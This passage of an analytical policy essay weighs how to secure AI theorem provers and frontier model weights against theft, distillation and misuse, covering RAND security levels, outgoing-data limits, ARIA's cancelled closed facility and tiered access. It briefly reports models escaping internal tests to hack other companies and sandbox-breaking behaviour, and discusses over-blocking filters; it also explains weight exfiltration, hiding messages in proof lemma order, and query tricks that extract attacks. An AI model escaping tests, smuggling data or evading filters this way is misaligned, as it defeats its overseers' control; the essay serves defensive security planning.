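| Distillation through ordinary access | A different model with some of the same abilities | Probably weeks or months | The owner can close accounts but cannot recall answers |
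| A leak of training methods | Instructions, but no model | Days for a harness, probably months for a training recipe | Nothing |
| Deliberate open release | The whole model, for everyone | At once | The owner can stop offering downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Independent rebuilding | A comparable model | However long rivals take to catch up | Nothing, since nobody has taken anything |

### Stealing the weights

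Training a leading model takes a great deal of data, computing power and skill, and GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who copies a model's weights avoids that expense. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concluded that a thief would then need only the model's architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together) and the computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

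Running a model with a terabyte of weights still takes about a terabyte of fast memory, which means at least one server full of high-end AI chips. The hardest proofs also take many agents at once. Ganguly and colleagues used more than 300 copies of an agent on some problems, so a thief with one server would work much more slowly than the owner.

The owner may not notice the theft, because the original file is still there. According to RAND, the most persistent intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. RAND counts one permanent leak of a leading model as certain and a second as arguable, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

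RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees, placing a spy among job applicants and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a dishonest engineer. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

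Outsiders can also use a model without copying it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a contractor access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used that access to reach the model on the day its limited release began. The owner can end such access by closing the account, but the group keeps whatever it has already produced. A model can also start a breach itself. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked other companies.

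### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop. It also suggests measures for each level. From the third level up, these include multiple independent layers of security, so that an intruder who gets through one still has to defeat the others.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
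|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
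| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. The rules on moving data should prevent even authorised staff from carrying much of it out of the room. RAND also calls for formal verification of key hardware, which a prover could help with. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

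The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system would ever do much to hinder a top state's most important operations. Judging this is difficult partly because the public record leaves out most of these operations, so estimates based on known attacks will tend to be too low.

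The lists of measures may also be out of date. RAND assumed that only the strongest attackers have large stocks of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finds flaws in almost every program it examines, and a model like that could give a criminal gang its own stock. SL3 would still mean keeping such a gang out, but doing so would take stronger measures than RAND listed in 2024.

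### Where the leading developers stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal 2026) describes the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

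Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reviewers without that access could miss some defences. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in an August risk report, which Faisal quotes. The company described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer can stop such attackers.

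A break-in that July suggests that even a rating of SL3 may be generous. The security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems by taking over two employees' accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. Using Claude tools, Hacktron reached the company's internal source code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. A company can guard its weights separately, so access to source code doesn't guarantee access to them. Still, a start-up has far fewer resources than the crime syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop.

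The companies have begun to hire from US intelligence to improve their security, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This fits RAND's advice for SL4, which includes a security team with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Hiring is probably one of the easier steps, because many of the other measures would slow down research.

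A foreign state that tried hard enough could probably steal the general model behind a grid operator's proofs. The operator can do little about this except choose a supplier with better security or use a weaker prover.

### A limit on outgoing data

One of RAND's measures for SL4 is a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The time a thief needs to copy a file over a network is:

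time = size of the file / speed of the connection

A general model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A fast office connection carries one gigabit per second, so copying the model takes about 2.2 hours. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days.

| File | Size | At one gigabit per second | At one gigabyte per day |
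|---|---|---|---|
| General model, a trillion weights | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 days |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, larger version | 32 GB | 4.3 minutes | 32 days |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller version | 8 GB | 64 seconds | 8 days |
| 400,000 worked examples for training a prover | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 4 days |
| The proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 0.85 GB | 7 seconds | 20 hours |

The sizes are calculated assuming one byte per weight for the provers, 10 kilobytes per example, and 50 bytes per line of the proof.

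The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Whether the limits make sense probably depends on what the model is for. A chatbot service that sends 10 kilobytes of text a day to each of 100 million people sends out a terabyte daily, as much as the weights, so any volume limit that let those answers through would let the weights through too.

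A facility that only writes proofs has much less to send. ARIA's boxed prover would have been one, since its output was to go to a proof checker. Even the Riemann proof, which is exceptionally long, could be sent out within a day. An operator who needs only short certificates for battery controllers could lower the limit to 10 megabytes a day. Copying the trillion weights would then take about 270 years, but unusually long proofs would also be delayed, and the Riemann proof would take 85 days to send.

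The limit protects large models much better than small ones. At a gigabyte a day, a thief could copy the smaller Goedel prover in just over a week. That matters little for Goedel-Prover-V2, which anyone can download, but a company with a small secret prover could not rely on the limit alone.

A thief can also cut the 1,000 days to 500 by rounding each weight to half a byte, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. Intruders who stay hidden for years have enough time to finish, so the owner still has to look for them. The limit mainly gives the owner more time to find them before they have a complete copy. A partial copy is worth very little, because a model with most of its weights missing doesn't work.

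This assumes the thief has to use the slow connection. An employee who carries out a disk avoids it, and so does an intruder who finds a spare copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

### Checked proofs as training data

The limit does almost nothing to stop distillation, because the proofs themselves are what the taker needs. Someone who wants to train a prover on another's proofs could proceed like this:

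1. Send the prover a large number of theorem statements, or collect proofs that its owner has published.
2. Run Lean on every proof and discard any that fail.
3. Train a smaller model to write each proof when given the statement.
4. Let the new model attempt fresh theorems, keep the proofs that Lean accepts, and train on those as well.

Step 2 is difficult with most other material. For example, a company that trains a model on a chatbot's medical advice has no easy way to find the wrong answers. But a proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly correct. Lean's check therefore lets a competitor train on a prover's output without trusting the prover, just as it lets a grid operator use an untrusted prover.

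Step 4 can make the new model better than the old one, at least on a narrow task, because Lean checks which proofs are correct. This probably happened with Goedel-Code-Prover, which was trained on more than 400,000 examples written by larger general models and then outperformed newer models of that kind, though the test was unequal. At 10 kilobytes each, 400,000 such examples could be transferred in four days under a limit of one gigabyte a day.

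Publishing a long proof helps everyone who trains provers. If the lemmas in the Riemann proof average 20 lines, its 17 million lines contain about 850,000 statements with checked proofs, twice as many examples as Li and colleagues used. Many of the lemmas are probably routine or nearly identical, so a model may learn much less from them than from the same number of varied examples.

A prover trained only on proofs may well be less dangerous than the model that wrote them. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, imitation improved a model's mathematics but made it worse at coding. If the same is true of Lean proofs, a competitor who learns from published proofs gets much of the protective skill but little of the hacking skill, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets both.

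### Distillation on an industrial scale

Companies that distil a general model usually want more than its proofs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies believe the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, but object to companies using it in secret, against the terms of service, to copy a competitor's product.

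According to the agencies, Moonshot AI distilled mathematical and software engineering skills from several American models and used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Ganguly and colleagues used Fable 5, a general model, to prove nearly all of PutnamBench, so the warning applies directly to provers.

In the warning, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in the second half of 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 and the first version of V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Even so, the warning seems more reliable on whether the campaigns took place than on which data went into which model.

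To avoid detection, the companies spread their requests across cloud services, resellers that strip out customer information, and a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Lawfare cites Anthropic's February 2026 figures of 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Google reported an attack on Gemini that used only 100,000 queries.

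The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers would work badly for proofs. If the company puts an error in a proof, Lean rejects it, and the distiller discards it and tries again. The company could still send valid proofs that are needlessly long or hard to learn from, but it would also send them to any honest customer it wrongly suspected. Watching for suspicious use looks more promising. A facility that writes proofs for a few dozen known grid operators would notice if one of them suddenly asked for 400,000 proofs.

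A finished proof doesn't show how the prover found it. General models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies tend to hide these reasoning traces, partly because they are so useful for distillation. A prover's trace might record which lemmas it tried, why they failed and what made it change its approach. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that the model can keep working. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. So an owner who publishes every proof still has good reason to keep the traces secret.

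The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that foreign companies cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models by copying them this way. The First Proof results are consistent with his claim, since the system built on Kimi K3 did far worse than GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the original's ability is lost in copying, because Moonshot AI reportedly trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5 and older models, not GPT-6 Astra.

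### Leaked methods and independent rebuilding

RAND concentrated on weights partly because a model's architecture is even harder to guard. An engineer can remember the architecture and take that knowledge to a new job, while a terabyte of weights is difficult to move unnoticed. Many employees also need to know the architecture for their work, whereas most can use the weights through software that doesn't allow copying. Training methods probably leak just as easily, for the same reasons.

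Such a leak reportedly happened in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A malicious intruder could also have learned a good deal about how OpenAI builds its models from the source code that Hacktron reached in July.

A leaked training recipe is useful only to people with the chips, data and money to follow it. A leaked harness is much easier to use, because it works with a model that someone else has already trained. If Google had kept its LEAP harness secret, an employee could have emailed it to a competitor and given them much the same improvement that Gemini got from it.

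Rivals can also develop the same ability independently. AxiomProver, LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved the 12 Putnam problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. Keeping one of these systems secret would not have stopped the others from gaining the ability. News of a success may also help competitors, who learn from it that a problem can be solved and is worth spending money on.

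### How long secrecy lasts

Developers who openly release a model's weights give everyone what a thief would get. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can't reverse the decision, because they lose control of the weights once they publish them. Open release also has advantages for verification. A grid operator, for example, can run the prover on its own computers without sending a detailed model of the grid to an AI company, and can keep using it if the company closes.

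Because some developers release strong models openly, secrecy protects an ability only until an open-weight model catches up. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the delay from benchmark scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a longer delay for cybersecurity.

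A company that releases a closed model today can therefore expect a free model of similar general ability in about three months, and one of similar hacking ability in six or seven. Someone who steals the closed model a month after its release is about two months ahead of free models in general ability and five or six months ahead in hacking.

These figures could be too low for a strong prover. They come from benchmarks, and Kimi K3's result on First Proof suggests that open-weight models may be further behind on research mathematics. They also count from a model's public release, so if a company first uses a prover internally for four months, anyone who steals it at the start of that period gains four more months. Distillation probably shortens the delay, so better protection against it might make secrecy last longer.

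The owner of a large prover can also use the delay to choose a limit on outgoing data. A terabyte spread over seven months, or about 210 days, is just under five gigabytes a day. With a limit of five gigabytes a day, an intruder who had to use the slow connection and started copying the weights on the day of release would finish at about the time a free model with similar hacking skills came out. If the thief rounds the weights to half a byte each, the limit has to be about 2.4 gigabytes a day, which is still enough to send out the whole Riemann proof twice.

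## Keeping the prover closed while releasing its proofs

A limit on outgoing data suits a facility that sends out only proofs. In 2025 ARIA looked for an organisation to run such a facility under unusually strict rules, but it cancelled the plan before choosing one. AI companies instead sell access to very strong provers and try to block harmful uses.

### ARIA's plan for a closed organisation

In its April 2025 call, ARIA warned that the machine learning it wanted would, if it worked, come with "substantial misuse risks". The organisation would need security good enough to stop these abilities from spreading by accident, because nobody could reverse the spread. ARIA offered £18 million to a single UK non-profit, for work with four aims:

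- **World modelling:** AI that helps experts turn their knowledge, including their uncertainty, into a mathematical model that people can inspect.
- **Coherent reasoning:** efficient ways to draw correct conclusions from the model when an exact calculation would take too long.
- **Safety verification:** AI that shows whether a plan meets the safety specification, for instance by searching for a proof certificate.
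- **Policy training:** controllers that do their job well and come with a safety guarantee for a limited period, plus a more cautious backup.

The verification work would have produced the prover. World modelling carries a separate risk because an accurate model of how a power grid fails also helps a saboteur.

ARIA refused to fund for-profit companies, or universities that wanted to host the work themselves, because it did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. A company or university could still take part if it set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.

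ARIA paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Its June call for those proposals allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. Applicants had to explain, for example, how they would keep the inventions from passing to another company after a restructuring. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

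The June call describes a "secure production facility" that would contain powerful AI and release narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. It refers applicants to RAND's report for suitable security measures, which had to protect concrete ideas for algorithms as well as weights. An earlier document, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, recommends keeping most inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them, since a patent discloses how an invention works. Much of the research would not have been public by default.

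This secrecy was meant to stop others from building a similar prover with the same methods. It would probably have been the hardest part of the plan to maintain, because engineers remember methods when they change jobs. Outside researchers would also have learned less from the work, though they could still have checked the proofs.

The organisation also needed a way to review every release, including publications, online access, commercial licences and model weights. The review would have covered releases to ARIA's own partners, who were to build applications for industries such as energy. A separate group of researchers would have looked for weaknesses in how the organisation made release decisions.

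### Why ARIA cancelled the plan

In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. General models were likely to supply the abilities anyway, so Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably reject every proposal. When Dalrymple told colleagues this, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

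These reasons concern the value of the work rather than its dangers, but ARIA did mention dual-use risk when explaining a later change. The agency had planned a second round of funding for applications such as power grids, to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general chat access. It dropped that round and turned to cybersecurity, saying that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

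In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the new direction. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through systems that verify its output. Ammann thinks international agreement is now less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

The tools ARIA now funds are open source by default, and AI companies may use them to train better provers. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker gives a model feedback that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, and calls the arrangement "a win-win" because better provers will also make the tools more useful.

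The cancellation means ARIA will not create a dangerous prover and then lose it, which was one part of the original concern. The other part remains because others, mostly for-profit companies, are developing these abilities anyway. ARIA had considered such companies unsuitable hosts, and they did not have to satisfy it about their boards or how they decide what to release.

The open tools could also speed up the development of dangerous models, including open-weight ones. The effect is probably small, since developers already have Lean and can generate their own training tasks, as Ganguly and colleagues did with Aegis. The same tools should help defenders verify more software.

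### A ladder of access

An owner who wants people to benefit from a prover can give them access in steps:

| Step | What outsiders receive | Main misuse it allows | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proofs and verified artefacts | Finished programs, controllers and proofs | Training another prover on the proofs; looking for weaknesses that the theorems leave out | Can stop publishing, but cannot recall copies |
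| 2. World model | The mathematical description behind the proofs | Searching for the most harmful action | Nothing |
| 3. Supervised queries | Screened answers to their own questions | Requesting attacks, openly or in disguise | Can refuse further questions |
| 4. Weights | The model | Anything the model can do, unsupervised | Nothing |

The best order depends on the system. For open-source software, the world model is mainly the code and a description of the processor. Both are often public already, so publishing the model adds little risk. For a power grid, publishing a detailed model may be more dangerous than answering carefully screened questions.

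Even releasing only proofs can give an attack away. Suppose a program crashes on the input 4711 and on no other. The prover cannot show that the program never crashes, but it can prove:

for every input x: if x ≠ 4711, the program does not crash on x

This safety theorem is true, but an attacker can learn from it exactly which input to try. Most conditions, such as the 64 MB limit in Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries, are less revealing. But any condition that excludes some inputs is a hint about where to look, so the owner should have the excluded cases checked before publishing.

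An untrusted prover or a dishonest employee could also hide a message in a valid proof. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) orders. Lean accepts every order, so the choice can encode about 61 bits, or just under eight characters of text. That is far too little to smuggle out a model's weights, but a few proofs could carry a password or the input that crashes a program. The owner can reduce this risk by rewriting each proof with standard names and ordering before releasing it.

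Ammann wants ARIA's tools to preserve "branches, dead ends, and successful paths", which would help people audit the work. Like reasoning traces, this record should stay private when the owner publishes the proof.

Supervised queries are riskier because outsiders choose the questions. Suppose the owner never sends out a counterexample, and answers each question with either a safety proof or "not proved". A customer has a program that reads a 64-bit number and crashes on exactly one of the 2^64 possible values. The customer can then find that value:

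1. Ask for a proof that the program is safe on the lower half of the range.
2. If a proof comes back, the bad value is in the upper half. If not, it is probably in the lower half.
3. Ask the same question about half of what remains, and continue.

After 64 questions, only one value is left. The method relies on the prover finding a proof whenever a range is safe, so it works better as provers improve. The owner can defend against it by accepting only questions about the whole program, or by watching for questions about shrinking ranges.

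Releasing the weights removes all of this supervision. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the owner cannot see what people do on their own computers. Rescorla adds that as techniques for removing refusals improve, they may also work on models that seemed safe at release.

A grid operator who wants a safe controller usually needs only the first step, as long as inspectors also have access to the world model. Companies that write software every day have a better case for supervised queries, because each new version needs a new proof.

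### A customer with someone else's program

Suppose a customer sends the facility a copy of a water company's pump software and asks for a proof that:

there is an input x that makes the software stop every pump

The customer does not own the software. If the statement is true and the proof is constructive, the proof contains the attack.

The facility has to control what it sends back and who receives it, because refusing every question that begins "there is an input" would not be enough. A customer could instead ask for a proof that the pumps never all stop, which leads to the same search, and wait for the counterexample when the attempt fails.

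One option is to answer only yes or no when asked whether a program has a dangerous input. That would help an honest buyer choose between two pump programs, but it would also help an attacker choose which water company to target. The attacker could then ask further questions to narrow down the input. A zero-knowledge proof would show that a dangerous input exists without revealing it, but it has the same drawbacks.

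A better option is to send the result only to the software's maker. An honest customer benefits once the maker fixes the program, and a hostile one gets nothing. But the facility has to identify the maker, and some old programs no longer have one. The facility also holds a working attack until the fix is ready, so it needs to protect its results as well as its prover.

Anthropic already has rules for similar cases. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use its general models to look for flaws in their own source code. Security firms working for clients need special approval and may examine only code and systems that the client "owns or operates". In-house teams that want to run test attacks must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance.

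These rules would exclude the hostile customer if someone checks that customers meet them. Having a copy of a program is poor evidence of owning it, since anyone can download open-source code and a manufacturer may sell the same pump software to hundreds of water companies. A strict ownership rule would also exclude some honest people, so Anthropic lets approved researchers look for flaws in other organisations' products under certain conditions, such as when a company offers rewards for reporting them.

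For client work, Anthropic accepts applications for what it calls a managed service, in which a security firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. A prover facility could work in much the same way. Its staff would check that the client controls the program, read the theorem and its conditions, and decide whether to release the proof. This would be slow, but the staff would not have to follow the proof, because Lean checks it.

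A facility can also leave it to the people responsible for a program to request the search. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that scans open-source projects for flaws. Each project must opt in, so a stranger cannot use the service to request an attack on somebody else's program. But it doesn't help projects that nobody maintains, and a hostile customer can still try another model.

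### How Anthropic divides access to one model

Anthropic's current arrangement began in June 2026 with a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, and a safeguarded version for everyone, Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). The latest versions came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

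During testing, the new models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. ARIA would have kept provers like these closed and released their proofs. Anthropic sells the models to anyone and tries to block only dangerous uses.

In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use" and explains that its general models block most of this work. Professionals can apply for one of three levels of access:

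| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

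Individuals must show photo ID and may have to take a live picture of themselves. Organisations must give their registration details, and those that want Red Team Access also need evidence of past security work. All three levels forbid extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally records what approved users do so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic may also turn down an applicant if someone could divert the abilities of Anthropic's technology or force the applicant to share them, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A prover's owner would likewise have to consider where proofs might end up when a customer wants them on behalf of somebody else.

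OpenAI similarly restricted its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April, according to a newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter also describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon, so these checks can be quick. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days, but reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than its two-week target.

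The filters on the general models also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed 55% fewer blocked requests than before, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. Safeguards could be as strong with fewer blocks if the old filters mostly stopped harmless requests, but we can't tell from a count of blocked requests how many harmful ones got through.

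Determined users have bypassed the safeguards before. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one bypass led to US export controls, and that the models returned in July with a filter that stops that technique in over 99% of cases.

### Pausing releases and keeping models internal

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A few days earlier, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model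 internal doesn't make it safe.

A company can keep a model internal and still release its proofs, as OpenAI did with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and Anthropic did with its algorithm for 3-SAT. Hostile customers cannot query such a model at all, which is an advantage over screening every request.

But Anthropic is right that keeping the prover closed doesn't end the danger. Employees can still misuse it, and a thief who copies it gets a longer lead over the public.

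Keeping the prover closed also denies defenders access to it. The AI company alone would decide which programs to verify, and a small water company might struggle to get its pump software verified. An internal prover protects the public best if its owner uses a good deal of computing power on other people's software and delivers the results before an open model can find the same flaws.

### Whether credentials can stop misuse

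*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for checking who the users are. The same question about a virus can be harmless from a medical researcher and dangerous from a terrorist, so a system that judges only the words of a request has to refuse some researchers or help some terrorists. Models do try to infer a user's purpose from what the user writes, but users can lie.

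Wybitul proposes checking facts about users that are harder to fake. The system would sort a model's answers into risk categories, then compare the category with the user's verified credentials. In the simplest version, ordinary programming and everyday questions require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity require an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. When the system classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and explains which credentials the user needs. In borderline cases it answers but keeps extra records for later review. It refuses clearly harmful requests regardless of credentials.

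Companies usually detect restricted topics with a separate, smaller model, which may miss content that the main model can interpret. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the main model. During training, a small part of the model would learn only from examples in a risky field, and a gate would learn to switch that part on when a question needs it. Whenever the gate opened, the system would check the user's credentials. Researchers have tried the underlying training method only on smaller models. The gate also wouldn't protect against theft, since someone with the weights could remove the credential check.

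Anthropic's levels of access resemble this proposal, although Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher levels. Wybitul acknowledges that such systems raise problems of privacy and unequal access and will sometimes block harmless answers. They also depend on approved users keeping their access to themselves, which did not happen with the contractor with access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Provers add two difficulties. First, credentials establish who a customer is, but not whether the customer owns the pump software. An employee of a respected university could submit a program that belongs to someone else.

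Dangerous mathematics can also look harmless. Wybitul discusses attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, and expects credentials to stop them because they could not get answers in the restricted category. But the parts may not fall into any restricted category. Splitting a theorem into lemmas is a normal way to use a prover, and Lean can confirm that the lemmas together prove the theorem. The attack on HAWK depended on a symmetry of a lattice, and a question about that symmetry alone would look like pure mathematics. A filter would have to detect the symmetry's connection to a signature scheme, which experts had missed for two years.

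Rescorla, in a working draft of July 2026, is much more pessimistic and concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Companies can train a model to refuse or can filter its inputs and outputs, but users can phrase a request in endless ways, the model's behaviour is unpredictable, and researchers keep finding new ways past the defences. Most importantly, a skilled attacker who cannot get past them can download an open model instead. At best, good safeguards force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results.

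The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wybitul's controls apply to people who need a company's model, while Rescorla's argument is mainly about people who can manage without it. Rescorla also accepts that safeguards on closed models are modestly effective. A credential check may be a serious obstacle for an attacker with little money or skill, but it matters to a well-funded group only while closed models are clearly better than open ones. In cybersecurity, that lead is currently six or seven months.

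Such a delay helps only if defenders use it. Rescorla would start with the software in critical systems, such as hospitals, power and water, and with widely used open-source programs without a large company behind them. AI could rewrite much of this code in safer programming languages, which used to be too expensive. People cannot easily review so much new code. Rescorla thinks formal verification might help, and a closed prover could do that work.

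## Weighing the guarantees against the loss of the model

A closed prover that verifies hospital and water software is worth building only if its proofs prevent more harm than a stolen copy would cause. Nobody has measured either amount. The best evidence for the benefit predates AI provers and comes from a US military programme in which professional hackers attacked vehicles that ran partly verified software.

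### Attacks on verified vehicles

The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), ran from 2012 to 2017 at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that it began by giving a "Red Team" of hackers six weeks with the original vehicles, including all the documents and source code. The hackers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. They also got into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about the technology behind the programme, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

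Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new code had no memory errors and that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in and could not.

This result is weaker evidence for proofs than it seems, because the researchers added credentials, a new operating system and a safer programming language at the same time as the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so careful engineering without proofs might also have kept the Red Team out for six weeks.

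A later test gives a better idea of what the proofs contributed. It used seL4, a verified kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. On the quadcopter's main computer, seL4 kept two partitions apart. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. The theorem that matters here is roughly:

for every program p in the camera partition: p changes nothing outside it except through permitted channels

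The researchers gave the Red Team full control of the camera partition. The team destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software in a similar way, and in February 2017 it flew with people on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer. The attack damaged some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

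The theorem covers every program, including any that a stolen prover might write, so a thief would have to look for something it leaves out. The seL4 proofs do not cover leaks through timing, and HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The argument that the kernel's theorems make the helicopter safe is also partly informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make a drone fail. An AI model good at planning could probably search for such commands.

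DARPA reports that nobody has hacked the system since, even in a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. But the people who tried did not have the AI models of 2026.

### The cost of a proof

According to Fisher and colleagues, the seL4 kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, and improving the proof tools took another nine. ARIA gives a total of about 27 person-years in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, perhaps because it counts more of the surrounding work. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or about 48 for each of the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code.

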